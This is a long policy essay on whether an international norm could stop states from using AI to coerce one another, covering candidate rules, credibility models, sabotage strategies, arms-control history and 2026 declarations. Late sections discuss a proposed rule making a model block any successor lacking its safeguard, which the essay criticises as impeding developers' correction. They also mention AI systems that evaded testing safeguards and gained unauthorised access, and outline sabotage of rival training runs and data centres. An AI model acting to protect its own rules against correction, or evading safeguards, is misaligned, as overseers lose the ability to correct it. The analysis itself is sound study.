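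A good rule would forbid the blackout and the influence campaign. It would permit the sanctions, which resemble measures the International Court of Justice accepted in 1986. It would also permit the warning, because states may defend a victim of armed attack that asks for help. The submarine hunt is harder to judge because navies already look for one another's submarines, but finding all of them could leave the rival unable to retaliate.

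The survival rule covers the worst outcome but would be very hard for states to apply. The rival would plainly survive the blackout and the sanctions. After the influence campaign, it would still be a state with a seat at the UN, even if a series of such campaigns eventually left it with no policies of its own. In the submarine hunt, the rival would say that the leader could now disarm it in an afternoon, and the leader would answer that it had only located the submarines.

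A stricter survival rule could forbid capabilities that might threaten another state, but it would also stop a lot of useful work. Sensors that find submarines, for example, might also be useful to marine biologists. Patell and Guest point out that AI could help invent technologies that a state could then use against other states without further help from AI. Rivals would also need to be sure that the leader had no secret AI systems, which might mean tracking much of its computing power. Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents that define how a developer wants a model to behave. But a model asked to plan the sanctions would still have to work out whether they violated sovereignty.

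The deterrent rule has a much clearer boundary, because nuclear forces are few and almost entirely military. Yet it covers none of the five cases. Following a submarine is not attacking it, and a rule against following submarines would forbid what navies do every day. The rule would apply if the leader planted code that could block a launch order, which may be the most dangerous act described here. It could also unintentionally forbid some ordinary acts of war, since an army that jams its enemy's communications may cut off nuclear orders along with conventional ones. Violations might stay secret, because a government that found such code would be reluctant to announce that its missiles might not launch. Most countries have no nuclear forces for the rule to protect.

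The services rule would forbid the blackout, and everyone in the province would know that the power had failed. It would not forbid the submarine hunt or the influence campaign. It would permit the sanctions as long as "attack" meant breaking into or damaging something. If "attack" also meant depriving people of goods, the rule would forbid any embargo that left a hospital short of spare parts. The warning is hard to classify, because railways that carry an army usually carry commuters too. States could leave railways off the list of protected services, but Schelling's argument for simple limits applies here too, because every such exception would make the boundary less obvious.

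The ultimatum rule would forbid the demand that follows the blackout, but the leader could evade it by not saying who cut off the power and waiting a week to raise the treaty. The rule also doesn't cover the two cases in which the leader demands nothing. Its main fault is that it would forbid too much. Officials already use AI for ordinary work, so almost any firm demand could soon count as AI-backed. The sanctions would break the rule only because AI had chosen the parts, and the warning would break it even though it was meant to stop an invasion.

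| Rule | Catches | Misses | Forbids by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use of AI that threatens another state's survival | Possibly the submarine hunt | The blackout and the influence campaign | Research with peaceful uses, if the rule covers capabilities |
| No AI-enabled attack on nuclear command or retaliatory forces | None of the five cases, but would catch sabotage of a launch system | The blackout, the submarine hunt and the influence campaign | Wartime attacks on communications that also carry nuclear orders |
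| No AI-enabled attack on essential civilian services | The blackout | The submarine hunt and the influence campaign | Carrying out the warning, if railways are on the list |
| No AI-backed ultimatums | The demand after the blackout | The submarine hunt and the influence campaign | The sanctions and the warning |

No rule in the table forbids the influence campaign, and only a disputed reading of the survival rule forbids the submarine hunt. Both could give the leader lasting power over its rival without an attack or a demand. A bright line would therefore leave out some of the most effective forms of AI coercion. A vaguer rule could cover them, but governments would keep arguing about whether anyone had broken it.

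The services rule looks the most workable of the four, especially if it lists only a few services and doesn't mention AI. Meyer (2026), an adviser to the peace group ICT4Peace, calls for a similar rule, under which governments would publicly commit not to conduct offensive cyber operations against civilian critical infrastructure. This commitment would be firmer than the 2015 norm if it dropped the exception for operations a government considers lawful. The deterrent rule is also worth having, because breaking it could start a nuclear war, but states would have to enforce it largely out of public view.

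### Whether people could construct a line

Tannenwald's account of the taboo is somewhat encouraging, because people also had to construct the line on nuclear weapons, against the resistance of the strongest state. Eoin McNamara (2024) argues in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that institutions such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped create the nuclear stigma, and that a global treaty could similarly stigmatise particularly dangerous uses of AI.

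He also acknowledges that this would be harder for AI, because governments keep nuclear weapons inside the military, while AI is spreading throughout society. States would therefore struggle to agree on which dangers to prioritize. He suggests starting with narrower military uses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into force, and the most capable AI systems could become unrecognizable in a tenth of that time.

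Opponents of the bomb could also point to a physical difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Every nuclear weapon, however small, gets its energy from the atomic nucleus, and no conventional explosive does. Opponents still had to persuade people that this difference mattered. No comparable physical difference separates AI used for coercion from AI used for accounting.

A ban can depend on how a technology is used, as the ban on chemical weapons does. Chlorine purifies drinking water, but armies also used it to kill soldiers in the First World War. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries make and sell chlorine but forbids them to use it as a weapon. A rule about AI could also forbid certain uses, but some violations would be harder to see. A gas attack leaves victims whose symptoms doctors can recognise, and inspectors can take samples from the ground. Attacks on electricity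 and water supplies would also cause harm that people could see for themselves. But the public would usually have to trust what intelligence agencies told it before it could condemn a covert influence campaign.

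## Whether a norm could bind a state with a decisive lead

Even a rule with a clear boundary might not restrain a state that nobody can punish. Suppose every government agreed never to cut off another country's electricity, and engineers could always identify the attacker. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could still break the rule and admit it, because no other state could stop or punish it.

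Nuclear history does not clearly test whether a norm could bind a state with a decisive lead, because the United States had no quick and safe way to disarm the Soviet Union while it held a nuclear monopoly. Rivals would also have to judge a leading state's promise of restraint before that state gained a decisive lead, while they could still act. If they didn't believe the promise, it would not prevent a war, even if the state would have kept it.

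Patell and Guest ask how the United States could credibly promise not to trample other countries. Washington could keep this narrow promise and still use AI for a good deal of lesser coercion, so even complete success would provide only the most important part of a norm against AI coercion.

### How power changes a promise

The *power shift problem* is that a penalty that seems large today may be small compared with what a state could later gain by breaking the norm. A government that agreed to forfeit $100 billion if it misbehaved would be making a serious commitment today. If AI then made its economy ten times larger, losing the money would hurt much less, and it might have more to gain from dominating other states. Similarly, a state's present conduct is weak evidence of how it would act with a decisive lead, because it may behave differently once it no longer needs allies and trading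 partners.

The *type shift problem* is that intentions change too. The leaders who made the promise may leave office, and those who stay may want more once they can get it. Patell and Guest use a simple model to show how little doubt it takes to cause a war. A rival compares the harm from fighting now with the harm from being trampled later, multiplied by the chance of being trampled. With invented numbers, if war would do the rival 10 units of harm and trampling would do it 100, it should attack once it puts the chance of trampling above 10 percent. Even a rival certain that today's leaders are sincere could attack because it sees a one in eight chance that their successors will be ruthless.

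Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects China to distrust American promises because the United States has sometimes overthrown governments that challenged its interests. But he points out that even a certain victory could harm the winner. Subduing China might divert resources from a booming American economy and end profitable trade, and a few Chinese warheads might still be able to reach American cities. The United States may therefore be less tempted to break its promises than its rivals fear.

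### Why visible sacrifice fails as a signal

Governments often show they are serious by doing something expensive, such as mobilising an army, which suggests a country is willing to fight. A leading state might similarly try to demonstrate restraint by spending heavily on research into AI that respects other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest find that this spending cannot distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one. A version of their model with invented numbers shows why.

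| Outcome for the leading state | If it is restrained | If it is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| A rival starts a preventive war now | −10 | −10 |
| It gets a decisive lead and does not use it | 0 | 0 |
| It gets a decisive lead and tramples the rival | 0 | 50 |

Avoiding the war is worth 10 to the restrained state, which only wants peace, and 60 to the aggressive state, which escapes a loss of 10 and later gains 50. If a sacrifice of 8 would reassure the rival, both states will make it. If reassurance requires a sacrifice of 30, only the aggressive state will make it, because the restrained one would rather risk the war, so a very large sacrifice would, if anything, be a reason for suspicion.

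A penalty for breaking the promise is different because the restrained state never incurs it. With a penalty of 40, the aggressive state would make the promise, break it and still gain 10. It would keep the promise only if the penalty exceeded 50. Both kinds of state would then keep the promise, so the rival could rely on it without knowing which kind it faced.

An even larger penalty might lead the aggressive state to reveal its intentions by refusing to make the promise. Suppose it also thought it would lose more than 10 by leaving its lead unused, perhaps because the rival would catch up and threaten it. If the penalty were above 60, it would then prefer war now to making the promise.

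### Penalties that might be large enough

The most familiar penalty is an *audience cost*, the political damage a leader suffers for breaking a public commitment. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment that found such costs can make assurances credible, but they doubt the costs would be high enough here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a hostile government, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments mostly punish one another by withholding future cooperation, and a state that dominated them would need it less. Some penalty would probably remain, since ruling as a hated tyrant is less attractive than growing rich with willing partners.

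Material penalties don't depend on anyone's disapproval. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. But an aggressive leader might capture the chips while attacking its rival, and an AI boom might make them cheap to replace. Patell and Guest speculate that the United States could instead hand over things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

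Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked, or that shut down when they cross a border. These would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the arsenal and were hard to deceive. The leading state might fake an attack on itself to unlock them, and a rival might disguise a real attack to keep them locked. A third idea is a switch that would automatically cut power to the leading state's military data centres if it struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a loosely similar mechanism, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that Washington would accept any of this today.

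### Why partial reassurance may suffice

Rivals are unlikely to be sure that a decisive lead is coming, and Patell and Guest think that a government in doubt needs less reassurance. The rival in the earlier example attacks if it puts its risk of being trampled above 10 percent. If it is certain that the decisive lead is coming, the promise has to convince it that the chance of the leader abusing that lead is below 10 percent. If it gives even odds that such a lead is possible, and even odds that the leader would then get it, the promise could prevent a war by convincing the rival that the chance of abuse is below 40 percent.

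The promise may also only have to last until rivals catch up. A rival that expects to do so within five years needs to trust it for about that long. Regular diplomacy could help during that time, because each renewed assurance is some evidence that the leading state's aims have not changed.

This is the best argument for attempting reassurance, but the same arithmetic shows when reassurance would fail. As evidence grew that a decisive lead was possible and close, the chance of abuse that rivals could accept would fall from 40 percent towards 10 percent. The leader would then need to earn more trust while its growing power gave rivals more reason to doubt it.

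Rivals will also judge the promise by the leader's other actions. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation warns that reputations change slowly, that foreign audiences notice whatever fits their suspicions, and that they believe actions over words when the two conflict. A government that raced as fast as it could towards advanced AI would find it harder to reassure anyone, although slowing down might not improve its reputation much.

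### What a taboo would add

A penalty leaves the aggressive state's gain at 50 and sets a loss against it. A taboo would reduce the gain itself, because leaders who found trampling abhorrent would not want what it could bring them. This would help with both of Patell and Guest's problems. If people do not weigh a limit against the benefits, the limit does not need to grow as the benefits grow. A promise may mean little to anyone except the people who made it, but if a whole society shares a belief, the next government will probably share it too.

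The nuclear taboo worked through several groups. Some leaders had internalised it, some officials discouraged or delayed nuclear planning, and leaders who did not share the taboo, such as Eisenhower and Nixon, had to consider a public that did. A small group controlling very capable AI could weaken each of these restraints.

Leaders' own beliefs matter more when fewer of them have to agree. A small group could lack the taboo entirely even in a country where most people held it, particularly if its members owed their positions to loyalty. Rivals would have trouble telling, because a country's laws and opinion polls reveal little about what a few people would decide in private.

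Officials can stop an operation by refusing to take part only if leaders need them to carry it out. Suppose that one official in twenty would refuse an order to coerce another country, or would leak it, and that each decides independently. An operation that needs 100 people would almost certainly include at least one such person, while one that needs five would have less than a one-in-four chance of including one. AI agents that could find software flaws and write and run the attack would reduce the number of people needed, even if no one's moral beliefs changed. James Fearon, a political scientist, cites research in the Kreps and colleagues collection on a related danger, that an AI workforce loyal to a single leader could help a small group seize power at home.

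Voters can punish a leader only for actions they find out about. American law requires a president to tell congressional committees about covert action, but Patell and Guest describe exceptions that let a president tell only eight members of Congress or delay telling them, possibly indefinitely. Even a law about open war could fail to cover an AI attack. A 2014 bill would have required consultation on combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an automated attack could be over in an hour and involve no soldiers. The Iran surveys also suggest that many voters would forgive an attack that saved their own soldiers. A leader who used AI for surveillance at home might not need to worry about voters at all.

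A taboo would therefore protect better than a promise as long as power was spread among many people. Its strength against a small group would depend mostly on what its members believed, unless the AI systems would not carry out an order to coerce.

### Writing respect for sovereignty into AI systems

Patell and Guest suggest putting a commitment to other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that developers train models to follow. The United States has already promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and in its 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China, so the rule would extend an existing commitment to AI models.

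In its modest form, the rule would be a public signal. The government could strengthen the signal by requiring a public process for changing the document, an audit whenever anyone removed the rule, and tight limits on who could use a version without it. A president who wanted help with an attack would first have to get somebody to remove the rule, so a few officials would again have a chance to refuse.

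The ambitious version would be a guarantee that no American AI system could help trample another country. This runs into several technical obstacles:

- Users still find ways to make models do things that developers trained them to refuse.
- Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply undo much of that training. A government that controlled the leading models would have this access.
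- A rival would need to know that the rule was still in place and that no secret system lacked it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Kreps and colleagues collection, argue that inspections thorough enough to check AI limits would expose military and commercial secrets that states will not share.
- A model that obeyed the rule might help build a successor that did not. Delaney mentions a further rule under which a model must block attempts to create an AI without the safeguard.

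Delaney's addition would be dangerous if it worked. Developers need to be able to correct a model whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a model that protected its own rules might stop them from doing so. Patell and Guest add that a technique for making good principles permanent could also make malicious ones permanent. The modest version seems worth having, but a rival state could not safely rely on it for its survival.

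### The case for sabotage

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think that states cannot trust one another with *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They write that American promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia, for example. They expect powerful states to treat a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, whatever the rival has promised.

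*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an alternative called *mutual assured AI malfunction*. Under this strategy, a state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect them to disable its project. They would start with spying, then turn to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training or making its chips fail more often. If that did not work, they could openly attack data centres' cooling systems or the power plants supplying the centres, and eventually use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state could not easily protect itself, partly because an underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

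They suggest that fully autonomous AI research is worth deterring. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They reject voluntary pauses because armed forces want the capabilities a pause would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

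Sabotage requires no trust and takes place while the leader is still vulnerable. But it would do little to restrain a state that had already pulled ahead and could protect its data centres. It also conflicts with a norm against AI coercion. Critics at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it is self-defence against a bid for total dominance. A rule that protected civilian electricity would forbid many of the attacks on power plants that the strategy allows for, and an exception for plants that supply data centres would make it much less clear which attacks the rule forbids.

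Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat to attack a rival's AI-related targets isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of them in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and neither would know exactly when the other's progress had become intolerable. In an earlier essay, he and two RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas this strategy relies on threatening to strike first.

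Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a deterrent threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is. They also say that the race itself creates the danger of a hasty attack, and that their strategy would reduce that danger through inspections and clearer warnings.

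Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If it did that, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. These are one analyst's guesses, but they suggest that even someone who finds the logic of sabotage strong should not count on it.

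### Reducing the need for trust

Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls *Resilient Equilibrium*. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and the United States would use new AI capabilities with restraint. It would also watch foreign AI progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. The central element is resilience, which includes better cybersecurity, dispersed AI facilities and a society that can keep working when important systems fail. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

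Resilience would make a promise easier to believe by reducing the reward for breaking it. In the earlier example, if the rival could restore its power grid within minutes and still retaliate, the aggressive state's gain might fall from 50 to 20, so a penalty of just over 20 would be enough to restrain it.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. It calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster during the transition, however it unfolds, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

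Mazarr recommends dispersing, concealing and hardening AI facilities. Hendrycks and colleagues would object to some of these measures. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, because rivals could not stop a project they were unable to sabotage. Which advice is safer depends largely on how quickly a lead could grow. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would offer one country complete control. If he is right, protecting a data centre is mostly a sensible precaution, but if AI research could suddenly accelerate, rivals might see that protection as preparation for a bid to dominate them.

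### If no lead is decisive

Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could give any country a decisive lead over a well-prepared nuclear power. A disarming attack would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right on the first attempt. Nobody could rehearse it realistically, so even a superintelligent system could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could add decoys, choose its plans at random or smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's country. Russia and China could also move missile submarines into Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies. Fearon notes that the United States has been unable to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, even though North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy.

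Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, also sees much hype in predictions that military AI will transform deterrence. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, which she wrote with Benjamin Jensen, argues for an American foreign policy with fewer military commitments. On this view, a rival's lead in AI matters only if it is large enough to undermine America's own security.

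If these arguments are right, a promise between nuclear powers would be easier to keep, because breaking it would remain dangerous. A government that wrongly believed a decisive lead was coming might still attack. Even if Fearon is right, a state leading in AI might also be able to coerce countries without nuclear weapons at low risk.

The leader also has less reason to reassure those countries, since most could not start a war that would threaten it. Few could sabotage a superpower's data centres either, and many could not afford the resilience that Mazarr recommends. They would depend more than other countries on the leader believing that coercion was wrong.

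## How a norm could form, and what states and companies have done so far

The countries that would gain most from a norm against AI coercion are too weak to make a leading state accept it. Opponents of nuclear weapons had a similar problem, and they needed more than a decade to establish the taboo, even with Hiroshima as an example and a superpower's support. Campaigners have also stigmatised other weapons, sometimes before armies had used them much. Those cases give a better idea of whether a norm against AI coercion could form sooner, and without a disaster.

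### Poison gas

Governments tried to ban poison gas before anyone had used it on a large scale. In an 1899 declaration at The Hague, the main European powers promised not to fire projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it over the opposing trenches. Because they had fired no projectiles, Germany could claim that it had not broken the declaration's wording. Both sides used gas for the rest of the war. It killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured more than a million.

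The International Committee of the Red Cross appealed against gas in February 1918, during the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but states could still make and store them. Many governments also reserved the right to reply in kind, so for them the protocol banned only first use. American chemical companies, veterans' groups and the army's chemical warfare branch lobbied against the protocol, and the United States did not join until 1975.

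The strong states therefore gave up little in 1925, and gave up the weapons themselves only under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of its nearly 28,000 tonnes in July 2023. Both still had nuclear weapons and accurate conventional ones, and had little use for gas.

States have broken the rule several times. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. Iraq used it in the 1980s against Iran and against its own Kurdish citizens, and other governments did little to punish it. The most recent severe test came in Syria on 21 August 2013, when sarin killed hundreds of people in the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The American count was more than 1,400. President Obama, who had called chemical attacks a red line, threatened air strikes but did not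 carry them out. Under a deal between the United States and Russia, Syria joined the convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

The attacks continued. International investigators blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018. The United States bombed Syrian government targets after each attack, and Britain and France joined the second time. Syria denied responsibility, and Russia used its Security Council veto to end the UN's part in the investigations.

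The norm failed in Syria, where a government fighting for survival found gas useful and had a powerful protector, but it still affected how other countries responded. Conventional bombs and shells killed far more Syrians than gas did, yet it was because of gas that the United States fired missiles at Syria and that Syria had to give up most of its stockpile. For AI, the more worrying detail is that Syria used chlorine, which it could still legally own after 2013. An attacker who uses an everyday substance can more easily deny the attack. A state that led in AI would also need a protector less than Syria did.

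### Lasers and the weather

By the early 1990s several countries were developing lasers that could permanently damage a soldier's eyes from far away. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross then held meetings of laser specialists, eye doctors and psychiatrists, and in 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of American laser programmes. A Chinese company was already advertising a laser that could injure eyes from a few kilometres away.

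The Pentagon had resisted a ban on blinding lasers, partly because the lasers that soldiers use to measure distance can also harm eyes. But in September 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry renounced lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. On 13 October, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol that bans the use and transfer of such weapons. The Pentagon also cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that autumn.

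The protocol still allows armies to dazzle people temporarily, destroy sensors, and even blind someone as a side effect of a legitimate use. Because of these exceptions, the strong states gave up little by agreeing. Nobody has documented an army blinding people with lasers on a large scale. In 2018 the Pentagon said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen, and China denied it.

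The ban on environmental warfare came after the United States had used it secretly and on a limited scale. Between 1967 and 1972, the American military seeded clouds over the supply routes into South Vietnam, hoping that heavier rain would turn the roads to mud. Journalists exposed the programme in 1971 and 1972. Senator Claiborne Pell campaigned for a treaty, and in 1973 the Senate endorsed one by 82 votes to 10. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1975, and the treaty opened for signature in May 1977.

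The Environmental Modification Convention forbids the hostile use of environmental changes with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". The negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres, so seeding the clouds over a single valley might be legal. Neither superpower gave up much, because cloud seeding had not worked well enough to be of much military use. No member has shown that another broke the convention, but few are likely to have been tempted to.

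### How quickly a norm can form

The Geneva Protocol came ten years after Ypres, the laser ban came nine years after the Red Cross conference, and the weather convention came about six years after the first press reports. That is how long it took to write the rules, and leaders may take longer to believe in them. Nine years before the end of 2026, no language model could write a coherent page, so a norm that took as long to negotiate as the laser ban might arrive several generations of AI too late.

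The laser and weather bans show that a norm can start without a disaster. Most people can imagine going blind, so campaigners against blinding lasers could describe the harm to them before it had happened. But both bans covered a narrow act that armed forces could do without, whereas AI coercion is a broad category that a state with a large lead might very much want to use. Gas is a more worrying precedent, because the early promise contained a loophole that a government at war then used.

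A disaster might not produce a norm anyway. People could see the burns and blistered lungs that gas and atomic bombs caused, but the first clear case of AI coercion could look like a success, a possibility Schelling also raised about nuclear use in Korea. If a leading state used AI to black out an invader's railways and command posts for a day, and the invader went home without anyone dying, many people would call that humane compared with bombing. Campaigners would then have to stigmatise a tool whose first use most of the public had liked.

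The history of chemical weapons gives states a reason to agree on a rule about AI early, even a weak one. The 1899 Hague declaration on asphyxiating gases did not prevent Germany's gas attack at Ypres in 1915, but it let Germany's enemies accuse it of breaking its word. It also let diplomats present the 1925 Geneva Protocol as restoring an existing standard. Without a rule about AI, the first victim of an attack could object to the harm but could not accuse the attacker of breaking a commitment.

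### A taboo that one side proposes

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, calls for "an international taboo against the worst abuses of powerful AI". He means mass surveillance, mass propaganda and some offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons, and he would treat certain cases as crimes against humanity. He wants democracies to draw a hard line against such abuses at home first, then use it as a precedent abroad.

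Amodei's main target is totalitarian government with AI, whereas a norm against AI coercion would protect states from one another. The two overlap in places, since he also fears that a country with a large lead in AI could overpower the rest, a conflict he compares to a war between humans and mice. He doubts that nuclear deterrence would prevent this, because AI might find submarines or because a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never reach a point where a nuclear response made sense. If "mass propaganda" includes propaganda aimed at foreigners, his taboo would cover the secret influence campaign that every workable rule considered earlier left out. It would probably not cover an hour-long blackout.

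Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei favours pressure on autocracies. He wants the United States to stop selling AI chips to China and wants democracies to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily. He supports helping democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A coalition of democracies with predominance in AI could then contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He also raises a stronger version of his position, that people cannot accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists.

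One reason is that he thinks a lead in AI could become permanent, and he would much rather a democracy held it. But he worries that even in a democracy, AI would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, and he suggests oversight from outside the executive branch. His general test is that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Cutting off a hostile state's electricity might well pass that test, since democracies have bombed power stations in past wars.

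China seems unlikely to accept a taboo in this form, because it would have to give up tools it uses to govern while the United States kept tools it could use against China. A norm can take hold even if its origin is selfish, and the Soviet campaign to ban the bomb was also selfish. But the Soviet proposal would have bound both superpowers, which was part of its appeal to people who trusted neither.

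China has already endorsed something closer to a norm against AI coercion. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion, interfere in other countries' internal affairs or endanger their sovereignty. China gave up little by taking this position because it was second in AI, and Western governments accuse it of doing some of these things itself. Still, Amodei and the Chinese government both condemn mass manipulation of public opinion, though each is concerned about the other side doing it. A shared rule could begin with a ban on such manipulation if each side could check that the other was complying, but covert propaganda is among the hardest violations to detect.

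### What governments have agreed

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Norway and Finland, and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want AI to stay under human control, and they ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds. The United States abstained, according to Hallas's *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (2026), and neither China nor Russia signed.

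The signatories also declared that states and companies must develop and use AI "in line with international law". Of the autumn's statements, this one comes closest to a norm against AI coercion. It covers the kinds of coercion the law already forbids but adds no new prohibition.

The Paris Call followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, lists nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. AI developers promise to disclose what their models can do and to provide ways to shut them down, including during training. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories are to share information about serious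 incidents.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call is too weakly enforced. Stronger enforcement would not turn it into a norm against coercion, because the signers were worried about criminals, terrorists and AI that escapes control. A government could test a model thoroughly, publish the results, keep a shutdown switch and then use the model to threaten its neighbour's water supply without breaking a promise it made in Paris.

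The talks on autonomous weapons are the closest to traditional arms control. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty to which governments added a ban on laser weapons designed to blind in 1995. Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer had proposed negotiating a protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of two years, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Support was broad, with 98 states backing a legally binding instrument halfway through November's conference, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

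However, the convention works by consensus, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The 128 member countries settled on "elaborate". They will elaborate an instrument over the next two years, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), but its legal status is undecided. The United States was also reluctant to accept binding limits. The contrast with 1995 is discouraging, because the laser ban passed only weeks after the United States changed its position.

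Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most AI coercion. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the coming work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it regulates. Those rules concern how armies fight. An AI system that switches off a city's power in peacetime is not clearly a weapon under them, and a threat to use it is even less clearly one.

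States agree more widely that people, not machines, should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France committed to this in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed it in November 2024. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways of holding one another to account. He proposes a binding commitment and technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

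The principle concerns a state's control of its own weapons. The United States or China could keep humans in charge of all its missiles and still use AI to block a rival's launch orders. Kimball worries about attacks that use AI-guided weapons against other countries' nuclear infrastructure. He writes that India launched such an attack during its 2025 conflict with Pakistan, though India denied hitting a nuclear site. If governments cannot agree on what happened in that case, they would find it even harder to agree about an intrusion into a command network.

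Two other initiatives do not bind any government. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global framework on AI risks, which states have yet to negotiate. President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord in Washington on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-regulate.

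By early December 2026 none of these texts specifically forbade a state to coerce another with AI, probably because people had been frightened by a different danger. The leaders who signed the September call referred to AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Every government has an interest in preventing that. Governments would find it harder to sign a norm against coercion, because everyone would know which one or two countries it was aimed at.

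### Who might build it

The governments behind the September call resemble the African and Asian states that brought the 1961 declaration on nuclear weapons to the UN. They are numerous, they do not lead in the technology, and they want an institution in which the leading states would have to explain themselves. Several are also allies under American protection, which may make them reluctant to sponsor a rule that would mainly restrain the United States.

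Some opponents of nuclear weapons have already taken an interest in AI. *From Nuclear Weapons to Artificial Intelligence, a New Test of Humanity's Restraint* (Asagiri, 2026) describes an interfaith meeting in Assisi in October where religious leaders, disarmament campaigners and technologists discussed the dangers of nuclear weapons and AI together. Katsuko Tanaka, who survived the bombing of Hiroshima, took part in a forum on nuclear disarmament there. In July a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts had appealed from Rome against reckless use of AI in nuclear operations, according to the Arms Control Association. These people know how to build a stigma, but they have campaigned mainly about machines making life-and-death decisions, and the decision to coerce with AI may be entirely human.

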